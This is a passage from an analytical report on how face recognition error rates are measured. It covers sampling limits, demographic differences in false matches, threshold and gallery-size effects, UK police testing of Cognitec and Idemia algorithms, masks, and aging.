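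Suppose the true error rate is p, and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors at all is

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a perfect run would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

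p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 3,000 transactions without an error support an error rate limit of one in 1,000. To support an FMR limit of one in a million, a tester needs 3 million independent comparisons of different people without a false match.

This is harder than the number of possible comparisons suggests, because the comparisons aren't independent. Just 2,450 people make slightly more than 3 million pairs (2,450 × 2,449 / 2), but each person appears in 2,449 of them. Someone whose face the algorithm tends to confuse with others can cause a whole cluster of false matches, and if that person isn't in the sample, the test misses all of them.

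An invented example shows how much this can matter. One person in 2,000 has a face that the algorithm mistakes for one in every 500 other faces, and the algorithm makes no other false matches. About one pair in 1,000 includes such a person, and one in 500 of those pairs is a false match, so the true FMR is two in a million.

A random group of 2,450 people has about a 30 percent chance of including nobody with a confusable face. In that case, the tester would see no false matches in 3 million comparisons and report an FMR below one in a million, although the true rate is two in a million. If no person had appeared in more than one comparison, the chance of seeing no false matches would have been only about one in 400.

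But 3 million pairs in which nobody appears twice would require 6 million people. A collection of a million people yields only 500,000 such pairs, and a test with no errors on those pairs supports an upper limit on the error rate of six in a million.

Testers with large collections can count false matches instead of relying on error-free runs. A set of 100,000 people has about 5 billion pairs, so an FMR of one in a million would produce around 5,000 false matches. The uncertainty in the FMR depends on how many different people those matches involve. If they are spread across the whole collection, they are better evidence than if they all involve the same 50 people. A tester can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people, rather than pairs, and measuring how much the FMR changes.

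Miss rates are easier to estimate, because each person can supply a separate trial. If the 154,549 searches in the 2019 report were independent, 58 misses would put the true miss rate between roughly 0.03 and 0.05 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That range is narrow for a system whose workings NIST never saw, but it applies only to photographs like those in the test.

### A prototype, certain photographs and a chosen threshold

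Most of the algorithms that NIST tests are prototypes from companies' research laboratories. The version in a finished product may differ, perhaps because it has to run on cheaper hardware. One algorithm in NIST's slides needs 148 megabytes of memory, while another needs 5.6 gigabytes, which could be too much for a door lock. According to Grother's slides, the benchmarks are also not a certification.

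The test also uses existing photographs. Grother and colleagues call this a technology test. It is cheap, repeatable and fair, but it doesn't measure how often a camera rejects people or what staff do with a match. A scenario test can measure some of this by sending volunteers through a mock-up of an airport gate, for example, but time and cost limit it to hundreds of people. An operational test uses the real gate and the real public, but the testers don't know who is an impostor and may never find out.

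Results vary a lot even among NIST's own photographs. The lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) for kiosk photographs is about 24 times the lowest for visa and border photographs, although the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches.

The threshold can matter even more. In 2018 a Microsoft algorithm searched a gallery of 12 million people and failed to rank the right person first in 0.45 percent of searches. When NIST set a threshold that held FPIR to one in 1,000, the same algorithm failed in 15.8 percent of searches. In most of these failures it had found the right person, but with a score below the threshold.

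Grother answers the question "How accurate is face recognition?" in his slides by saying that a search will succeed 100 percent of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality, and the gallery photograph is "not more than X years old". He adds caveats for twins, attacks, covered faces, demographic differences and the details of the application. The slides give no value for X, and no single value would work, because some algorithms handle aging much better than others and a child's face changes much faster than an adult's.

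## Differences in error between groups of people

Most error rates that NIST publishes are averages over everyone in a collection of photographs. Testers can also split these rates by group, but in face recognition they were slow to do this fully.

### How the differences came to light

Researchers have known since at least 2003 that accuracy varies with age and sex, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka note in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). In 2011 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues described an "other-race effect" in algorithms, which tended to be more accurate on faces from the region where their developers worked. A likely reason is that developers train on the photographs they can get, many of which show local people.

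Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) brought wider public attention to these differences. It tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The highest error rate of any program was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

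Older test collections could easily have hidden this difference. In one that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, compared with 21.3 percent in their own. Suppose a program gets 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women wrong and 1 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate would be about 2.5 percent on the older collection and about 8 percent on the new one. A buyer could not tell from either average that the program fails for about one in three darker-skinned women.

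*Gender Shades* tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, but people often cite it as a test of face recognition. Grother and colleagues complain about this, as does the industry's trade group, the Security Industry Association, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. A program that guesses sex picks one of two built-in answers for a single photograph, while a face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and has no built-in categories. An algorithm could be bad at guessing sex and still be good at telling two women apart. But the study gave researchers a good reason to check whether face recognition had a similar problem.

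### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, portraits from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travelers entering the United States. The mugshots came with a record of the person's race. For the other photographs, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

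This was the first study to measure group differences in one-to-many search, 17 years after government tests began counting false positives in such searches.

False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and most algorithms showed these differences. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three, and the pattern of differences depended more on the algorithm.

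To measure false positives in one-to-one checks, the team compared about 442,000 application portraits with a similar number of portraits of other people, which made 195 billion pairs. Each algorithm used one fixed threshold, chosen to give a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 on mugshots. False match rates were generally highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and were lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women's rates were two to five times men's, and children and old people also had high rates. Among the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate.

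The table gives results for two of the algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. Each figure is the FMR when the algorithm compared men aged 35 to 50 with other men of that age from the same country.

| Country of birth | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 |
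| Ghana | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

The Imperial and Yitu algorithms both came close to the target for Polish men, but Imperial's rate was 200 times higher for Somali men. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. Yitu's algorithm did as well on Chinese men as on Polish men, so a high rate for East Asian faces isn't inevitable. But Yitu's rate for Somali men was nearly 80 times its rate for Polish men.

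The results for false negatives were less consistent. On mugshots, the algorithms missed Asian and American Indian people more often than white people, and they missed black people least often. On the border photographs, they generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others. Women and younger people often had higher miss rates, but there were so many exceptions that the team advised against generalizing. Miss rates varied more between algorithms than between groups, from below 0.5 percent for some algorithms to above 10 percent for others.

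### Poor photographs and shifted scores

False negatives depend heavily on how the photograph is taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page gives two examples. Poor lighting can underexpose a dark-skinned face or overexpose a fair-skinned one, and a camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall or very short person will photograph the face at an angle. In both cases the new picture looks less like the one on file.

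This could explain why the results for black people differed so much between mugshots and border photographs. In the late 1990s the FBI asked NIST to draw up standards for mugshots, and these took account of the need to photograph both dark and light skin well. Border photographs are taken in a hurry and often fall short of such standards. Grother and colleagues add that the mugshot result might have nothing to do with race, because the time between two photographs also has a large effect on misses and may have differed between groups.

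Sirotin (2021) provides more direct evidence from 148 commercial systems tested at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that works with the Department of Homeland Security. In at least 43 percent of the systems, similarity scores for images of the same person varied with people's characteristics. Scores tended to be lower for people who had darker faces, were taller or wore glasses. Sirotin suggests adjusting the lighting and camera, which might reduce some of these differences without changing the algorithm.

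False positives occur even when both photographs are excellent, so better photographs won't eliminate them. Two strangers from some groups typically get higher similarity scores, closer to the threshold for a match, than two strangers from other groups.

Even a modest shift in strangers' scores can have a large effect on false matches, because thresholds are usually far above the typical score for two strangers. Suppose strangers' scores in one group follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About one pair in 32,000 will reach it. If another group's average is one standard deviation higher, the same threshold is only three standard deviations above that average, and about one pair in 740 will reach it. The second group's false match rate is about 43 times as high, even though most of the two groups' scores overlap.

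If a group's same-person scores are also higher, the algorithm will fail to recognize its members less often. A team at the Florida Institute of Technology found this combination in mugshots: African Americans had more false positives than white people but fewer false negatives. Whether the algorithm is "less accurate" for African Americans depends on which error is being measured. Higher scores might help someone unlock a phone, but they also make false matches more likely, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person.

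The reason the scores shift is less clear. NIST suggests that the training data may have included too few photographs of some groups. Yitu's results fit this explanation, since the company said in 2017 that it had trained on roughly a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. But algorithms from several other Chinese developers, including SenseTime, had high false match rates for East Asian faces. The few algorithms from India and Bangladesh had no advantage on South Asian faces either.

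The results for Somalis are especially puzzling. Grother and colleagues considered and rejected wrong labels and a small sample as explanations. Most of the Somali women wore headdresses that covered their hair and ears, which might have made them look more alike to an algorithm, but this would not explain the results for the men, who almost never wore anything on their heads. The team measured the failure in great detail but did not investigate its causes further.

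An operator who discovers a high false match rate for one group can raise the threshold, but the system will then reject more genuine users from every group. A separate threshold for each group would avoid this. Grother and colleagues reject the idea, partly because impostors might look for stolen passports from countries with lenient thresholds.

### Summarizing the differences in one number

NIST now reports false match rates for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. Because 50 rates for each of several hundred algorithms are hard to compare, NIST also publishes summary measures. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the nth root of the product of n rates).

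Take four invented groups with 1, 2, 4 and 32 false matches per 100,000 comparisons:

geometric mean = (1 × 2 × 4 × 32)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

worst rate / geometric mean = 32 / 4 = 8

A result of 1 would mean that all the groups had the same rate. With the ordinary average of 9.75, the result would be only 3.3, because the worst group's high rate raises that average and makes the same inequality look smaller.

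Another measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It compares the average difference in error rate between every pair of groups with the average error rate. It is 0 when all rates are equal and gets closer to 1 as errors become concentrated in one group. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) includes both measures.

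NIST argued for such measures in Interagency Report 8429, a 2022 draft. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the worst false non-match rate was almost always between one and two times the geometric mean, while the worst false match rate ranged from about six to more than 300 times the geometric mean.

The company Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for men and women across the black and white test groups. The announcement covered only some of the groups tested, and the algorithm's false match rate for its worst group was 20.63 times the geometric mean.

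These measures describe how evenly errors fall on different groups, but not how many errors there are. An algorithm with 50 false matches per 100,000 in each of the four invented groups would get a perfect score, despite being worse for every group than the algorithm in the example. Howard (2022) gives the extreme case of an algorithm that matches everybody to everybody and therefore counts as "very fair". The ratio also can't be calculated if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero.

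Howard proposes comparing algorithms on both accuracy and how equal their error rates are across groups, and discarding any that another algorithm beats on both. Applying this method to NIST's figures cut 127 algorithms to nine. A buyer would still have to choose among the nine. One missed 0.22 percent of genuine pairs, while another missed 0.38 percent but had more equal error rates.

### From three times to 200 times

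Large differences remain in NIST's more recent search tests. The agency's slides, updated in December 2025, describe a gallery of about 350,000 people in eight groups: men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. One algorithm's FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times its FPIR for Eastern European women. Another algorithm's FPIR for each group was at most about three times its FPIR for Eastern European women.

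Part of the 200-fold difference probably comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches mostly involve people from the same group, an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances to match a stranger as an Eastern European woman did. The algorithm itself would then account for the remaining factor of about 60.

The gallery has the opposite effect for West African women, for whom NIST gives an example of a 19-fold difference. The gallery held only 10,675 of them, so on the same assumption the difference would have been about 50-fold if it had held as many West African women as Eastern European women. These are rough estimates, partly because the number of photographs per person varied. NIST warns that the results don't generalize to other galleries and recommends using them to compare algorithms on this one.

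### Do the best algorithms solve the problem?

The industry responded to the 2019 study by arguing that critics had concentrated on the wrong algorithms. The Security Industry Association (2020) argued that the study showed face recognition working far better across racial groups than the press had reported. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a more detailed case in *The Critics Were Wrong*. It accepted that most of the algorithms did better on men and on people with lighter skin, but said governments should buy only the most accurate ones, whose differences in error between groups were tiny.

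An algorithm can have more equal false positive rates across groups without being less accurate. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, Grother and colleagues could not detect differences in false positives between groups for certain algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. The NEC algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate they had tested.

ITIF also points out that an error rate can be many times higher for one group than for another and still be low. One algorithm falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but its false match rate for those women was only about one in 10,000 comparisons. That rate may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but it is less reassuring for a search that compares one face with millions of others.

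The claim about one-to-one checks is weaker. ITIF chose 17 algorithms from near the top of NIST's rankings. At a threshold that gave white men a false match rate of 0.01 percent, more than half of them had a rate of 0.03 percent or less for black men, Asian men and white women. This comparison leaves out black women and Asian women, even though NIST had found higher false positive rates for women and for black and Asian people.

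The Imperial College London algorithm is also one of ITIF's 17. Its overall accuracy was among the best, yet it falsely matched Somali men 200 times as often as Polish men. ITIF could not have found this difference in the mugshots it used for its false positive figures, because they are labeled by race but not by country of birth. The algorithm's false match rate for Somali men was about 11 times its rate for Ghanaian men, and American records would probably list both as black. An error rate for a group is therefore still an average, and it can hide differences within that group.

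Differences in error between groups can also depend on the threshold. ITIF found at least six leading search algorithms that had more false positives for black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another. A finding of no difference therefore applies only to the algorithm, threshold, photographs and way of grouping people used in the test.

Grother and colleagues chose not to average their results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A real system typically uses one algorithm, and they said its owner has a duty to "know their algorithm", ideally by testing it on the system's own photographs. An airport cannot predict how the algorithm it bought will perform from general claims that face recognition is biased or that the best algorithms are fair.

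Some owners can't look up their algorithm in NIST's tables. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, point out that NIST doesn't test cloud services, which customers use over the internet. They tested five such services, including Amazon's and Tencent's, on recent web photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes, and found lower accuracy for Asian women. Their method automatically labels which photographs show the same person, so that more people can run such tests. They spent about 200 hours checking those labels by hand.

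## How the threshold and the size of the database change the errors

An algorithm's error rate depends on the threshold and the size of the database it searches, so its owner can't know the rate from the algorithm alone. A police force can install exactly the software that a laboratory tested and get far more or far fewer false matches than the laboratory did.

### Why bigger galleries produce more false matches

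Suppose an algorithm searches a gallery of N people for someone who isn't in it. The search goes right only if all N comparisons score below the threshold. Each comparison does so with a chance of 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − FMR)^N. The rest of the time, the search returns at least one stranger:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million, the formula gives these results:

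| People in the gallery | FPIR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, FPIR is close to N × FMR, so a gallery with ten times as many people produces about ten times as many false positives. In larger galleries, N × FMR is the average number of strangers a search returns. With a million people the average is one, but some searches return two or three and 37 percent return none.

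Even a low FPIR can produce regular errors. NIST gives the example of a casino that looks for 500 known cheats with an FMR of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so if 10,000 people visit each day, there are five false alarms a day. Staff then have to check each one, perhaps by taking more photographs or looking at the visitor's car and companions.

An operator can raise the threshold to offset the extra false positives from a bigger gallery, but this causes more misses. Holding FPIR at one in 1,000 with a million people in the gallery requires an FMR of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion independent comparisons without a false match to support that limit.

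NIST cautions that the formula is wrong for some search algorithms. Some adjust each score using the other scores from the same search, so the score for two photographs depends on who else is in the gallery. Others arrange the gallery in a structure such as a graph and compare the probe with only part of it. With some algorithms, FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. This helps the operator, but it also means that testers have to measure search errors separately because they can't predict them from one-to-one results.

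The formula also assumes that everyone has the same chance of a false match. If a few people with confusable faces account for most false matches, a bigger gallery will often just add more false matches to searches that already had one. FPIR then grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

### Who is in the gallery

False matches are much more common between people of the same sex and similar origin. In NIST's search tests, they were generally at least ten times as common within such a group as between groups. A person's risk of being falsely matched therefore depends heavily on how many people from their group are in the gallery.

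To account for this, NIST replaces N × FMR with a sum over the groups in the gallery. Each term is the group's size times the rate at which the algorithm falsely matches its members with people like the one in the probe. In a made-up example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man.

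FPIR for women ≈ 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

FPIR for men ≈ 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

Women make up only a fifth of the gallery, yet a search for a woman is 25 times as likely to return a stranger as a search for a man. (The exact formula gives 18 percent for women instead of 20, so the approximation is close here.) If the gallery instead held 80,000 women and 20,000 men, the exact formula would give an FPIR of about 55 percent for women and 0.2 percent for men. The ratio would be about 275, with the same algorithm and threshold.

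Operators often take their threshold from the vendor, who may have calibrated it on a different mix of people. NIST advises testing the system before and after installation, and basing the threshold on the group with the highest FPIR.

### Ten years without an independent test

The Police National Database lets British police forces share intelligence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database gained face search in 2013, and an upgrade in 2021 replaced the algorithm. Officers compare an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or doorbell, with about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month.

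The Home Office commissioned independent testing only in winter 2023, although its own tests in 2022 had already given it reason to worry. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the new algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one in those tests, but also that women had more false positives than men and that performance varied between racial groups.

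The independent tester was the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of a search product from Cognitec, the version the police were using. The laboratory had custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary snapshots and selfies of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

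The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits it had added to the gallery. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of those searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who weren't in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person returned | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
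| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The figures that made the news were for a threshold of 0.80, at which the FPIR for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women and about 25 times the rate for Black men. At 0.85 the laboratory considered the differences too small to be statistically significant, and at 0.90 there were no false positives.

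The system looks more equal at the settings that produce the most false matches. At a threshold of 0.70, the FPIR for Black people was about four times the rate for white people, and at 0.80 it was more than 100 times. But a Black person's search was about nine times less likely to produce a false match at 0.80 than at 0.70.

The exact ratio at 0.80 is also uncertain. The standard error of the rate for white volunteers is as large as the rate itself, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for all of a group's false positives. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio. The difference was clearly large, but a sample of 401 people is too small to show how large.

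Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a gap in miss rates between racial groups. The system still found 98 percent of Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, but only 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers. It found 83 percent of Black men.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. In an earlier test for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, the laboratory examined NEC's software using largely the same photographs and found no variation between groups in searches of this kind, according to the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*.

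Even with the algorithm, gallery and threshold fixed, the errors depend on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of probes from each of the six groups, 34 percent of searches for people who were not in the gallery returned somebody. Black women made up 37 percent of the top candidates and white men 4 percent. The National Physical Laboratory then reweighted the probes to match the mix of people the police arrest. After that change, 13 percent of those searches returned somebody, and Black women made up 9 percent of the top candidates and white men 29 percent.

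The errors can harm these false candidates, because a stranger in the gallery may become a suspect. The person in the probe photograph, who may have committed the crime, loses nothing when the system returns someone else.

### The undisclosed threshold

The Home Office reported that at "the operational setting used by police", the algorithm returned a match in over 99 percent of searches when the right person was in the gallery. It also reported that, at this setting, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

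The department and the National Police Chiefs' Council both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the setting, but the laboratory's table shows roughly how high it could be. The algorithm found the right person in 97.4 percent of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and in 99.0 percent at 0.80, so a setting that finds the right person in more than 99 percent of searches must be about 0.80 or lower. The differences in false positives between groups were large at every threshold the laboratory reported in that range.

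The real database is also about 100 times as large as the laboratory's gallery. Suppose its photographs have the same mix of people as the arrest figures the laboratory cites, and that false matches happen only within a group. The database would then hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women and about 2.5 million of white women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test.

At a threshold of 0.80, the formula predicts that the FPIR would rise from 9.9 percent to nearly 50 percent for Black women and from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent for white women. The ratio between the groups would shrink from about 100 to about six. These estimates are probably too high, because some faces produce many more false matches than others. They also assume that Cognitec's algorithm follows the formula. Still, they suggest that neither the laboratory's rates nor its ratios describe what happens in a police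 search.

### From 56 percent to 14 percent

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences between groups were much smaller. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, the number producing a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

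Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

It is hard to tell from these figures how many correct leads the police lost at the higher threshold. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut the share of correct matches from 99.0 to 91.9 percent. If all the earlier leads had been correct, and the police's photographs had been as good as the laboratory's, the share of searches with a possible match would have fallen from 56 percent to about 52 percent, but it fell to 14 percent. The larger drop could mean that many of the earlier leads were wrong, that the police's photographs were worse, or both.

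Most of the missing leads may have been false matches, or images from real investigations may be so much worse than the volunteers' pictures that correct matches often score below the higher threshold. Both are probably part of the explanation. If the leads were mostly false, the forces were asking for the return of thousands of wrong names a month, but if many were correct, the higher threshold was leaving offenders unidentified. The police could have found out by following up a sample of the missing leads to see how many named the right person.

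The Home Office published the test results on December 4, 2025. The next day the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*).

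In the summary published with the test results, the Home Office relied mainly on people to catch the errors. A trained user and an investigating officer must look at every possible match and find other evidence before acting on it. The department said these safeguards had always been in place and that the police had reissued the training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and had bought a new algorithm.

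*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's current version was 5.9, newer than the one the Home Office was using. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias.

### The replacement algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the new algorithm, made by Idemia, on the same volunteers' photographs. When the right person was in the gallery, their score was always at least 3,981. When the person was absent, the highest score of any stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between these two scores gave no errors of either kind, so error rates did not differ between groups.

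The width of that range was a major advantage for Idemia on this test, but differences between groups appeared outside it. At a threshold of 2,010, the overall FPIR was 5 percent. It was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, but with so few volunteers the laboratory could confirm only a difference by age. At 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4 percent of Asian volunteers and 92.5 percent of Black volunteers, a statistically significant difference.

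The range may be narrower in practice. A gallery 100 times as large gives strangers many more chances to get a high score, and blurry images can lower the scores of correct matches. The test also included only 60 Black women. If none of them had a false match, the rule of three still allows for up to about 5 percent of Black women being prone to false matches.

The Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", which is accurate as long as someone chooses those settings. It planned operational tests for early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected to put the algorithm into service that year. A police inspectors' report published in November 2026 still found a bias against ethnic minorities, so the old algorithm may have stayed in use longer than planned (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective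 Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). The same month, the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Live cameras and shorter watchlists

Unlike a database search, live face recognition compares many faces with a relatively small list. A street camera checks tens of thousands of passers-by against a watchlist of perhaps a few thousand people. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The ICO, the data protection regulator, noted in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused its deployments over possible accuracy and bias risks.

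The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such system on video from five real deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The 401 volunteers had each walked past the cameras among the public, typically ten times. The laboratory used a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs, far more than the police use, to produce enough errors to count. It divided the resulting FPIR by 10 or 100 to estimate the rate for watchlists of a more realistic size.

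At a threshold of 55, which some deployments have used, the system recognized 89 percent of the people it should have. The estimated FPIR was one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. About 38,000 people passed the cameras on the busiest day in Oxford Street. At those rates, there would be about seven false alerts that day with the longer watchlist, and usually one or none with the shorter one.

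Black women had the highest FPIR at lower thresholds. The police's professional guidance suggests keeping FPIR below 0.1 percent in most situations.

| Threshold | People on the watchlist recognized | FPIR for Black women, watchlist of 18,000 | FPIR for Black women, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| 40 | 95.4% | 1.02% | 0.10% |

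The laboratory counted a difference between groups as unfair if it was statistically significant and left the worst-off group above the limit in the guidance. At thresholds of 45 and 50, the system was fair by this standard with 1,800 people on the watchlist but unfair with 18,000. At 40 it was unfair with both, because the unrounded figure for the shorter list was 0.103 percent. A police force could turn a fair system into an unfair one just by adding names to the watchlist. These findings depend on the division by 10 and 100, which is reliable only if Corsight's algorithm follows the formula.

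The verdict of "equitable" at a threshold of 55 is weaker than it sounds because only three volunteers set off false alerts at that setting, seven times in all. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that this is too few to reveal differences between groups, but its criteria treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as acceptable. A test with fewer volunteers would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so the system would have been more likely to pass.

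## When conditions differ from the test

An operator can choose the threshold and who goes into the gallery, but has much less control over the faces in front of the camera. Those faces, and the photographs of them, can change after the test.

### Masks

In early 2020 millions of people began wearing masks that covered the lower half of their faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, measured how masks affected 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The team had no time to photograph people in real masks, so it used software to draw masks on border photographs. It compared these with unmasked portraits from immigration applications, much as a border gate compares a masked traveler with a passport photo. The test used 6.2 million photographs of a million people.

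At an FMR of one in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3 percent of genuine pairs without masks. With the largest masks, which hid around 70 percent of the face, they missed about 5 percent. Other algorithms did far worse. Slides from NIST (2020) show one whose FNMR rose from 1 to 43 percent, while another's rose from 0.4 to 2.4 percent. A buyer who compared these two only on photographs without masks would have seen a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

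The mask's position, shape and color also affected error rates. For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied misses by about 10, and one that reached nearly to the eyes multiplied them by about 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many misses as round ones. Most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues did not know why. False matches became slightly less common with masks.

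Developers responded quickly, and by November Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, had tested 65 newer algorithms. The median FNMR on masked faces was about 25 percent lower than before, and some developers had cut theirs by a factor of 10. Most of the progress came from developers whose earlier algorithms had been less accurate. The lowest FNMR with the largest masks was still about 5 percent, and a few algorithms from before the pandemic were still among the most accurate. Some algorithms that missed fewer than 1 percent of uncovered faces still missed 10 to 40 percent of masked ones.

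The second study also found that when both photographs showed masked faces, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. Such comparisons could occur at an airport that photographs masked passengers at check-in and again at the gate. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept a roughly constant FMR with any combination of masked and unmasked faces. Ngan and colleagues suggested that software could detect masks and then compare only the area around the eyes.

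In both studies, software drew a solid-color mask on each face. Real masks have patterns and fit badly, and a dark one can make a camera overexpose the skin around the eyes. An airport that relied on these results would be assuming that real masks affect face recognition the same way as drawn ones.

### Aging

Every photograph in a gallery also goes out of date, but this change is gradual, while masks appeared within weeks. Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults, then searched for them with 10.3 million photographs taken up to 18 years later. For every algorithm, the passage of time increased misses considerably more than enlarging the gallery did, even to 12 million people. The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than moderately accurate ones made after four years.

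Developers have largely solved the problem of ageing in adult faces, at least in the best algorithms, though it took them years. By 2026, those algorithms did about as well on mugshots taken 12 years apart as on other mugshots.

Face recognition is much harder with children. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) tested four models on very young children photographed repeatedly over two years. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the best result was 48 percent of genuine pairs accepted, at the first follow-up session. Accuracy fell more sharply in later sessions. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) followed children for up to eight years and found that accuracy dropped noticeably after more than four years, which can happen within the five-year validity of a child's US passport.

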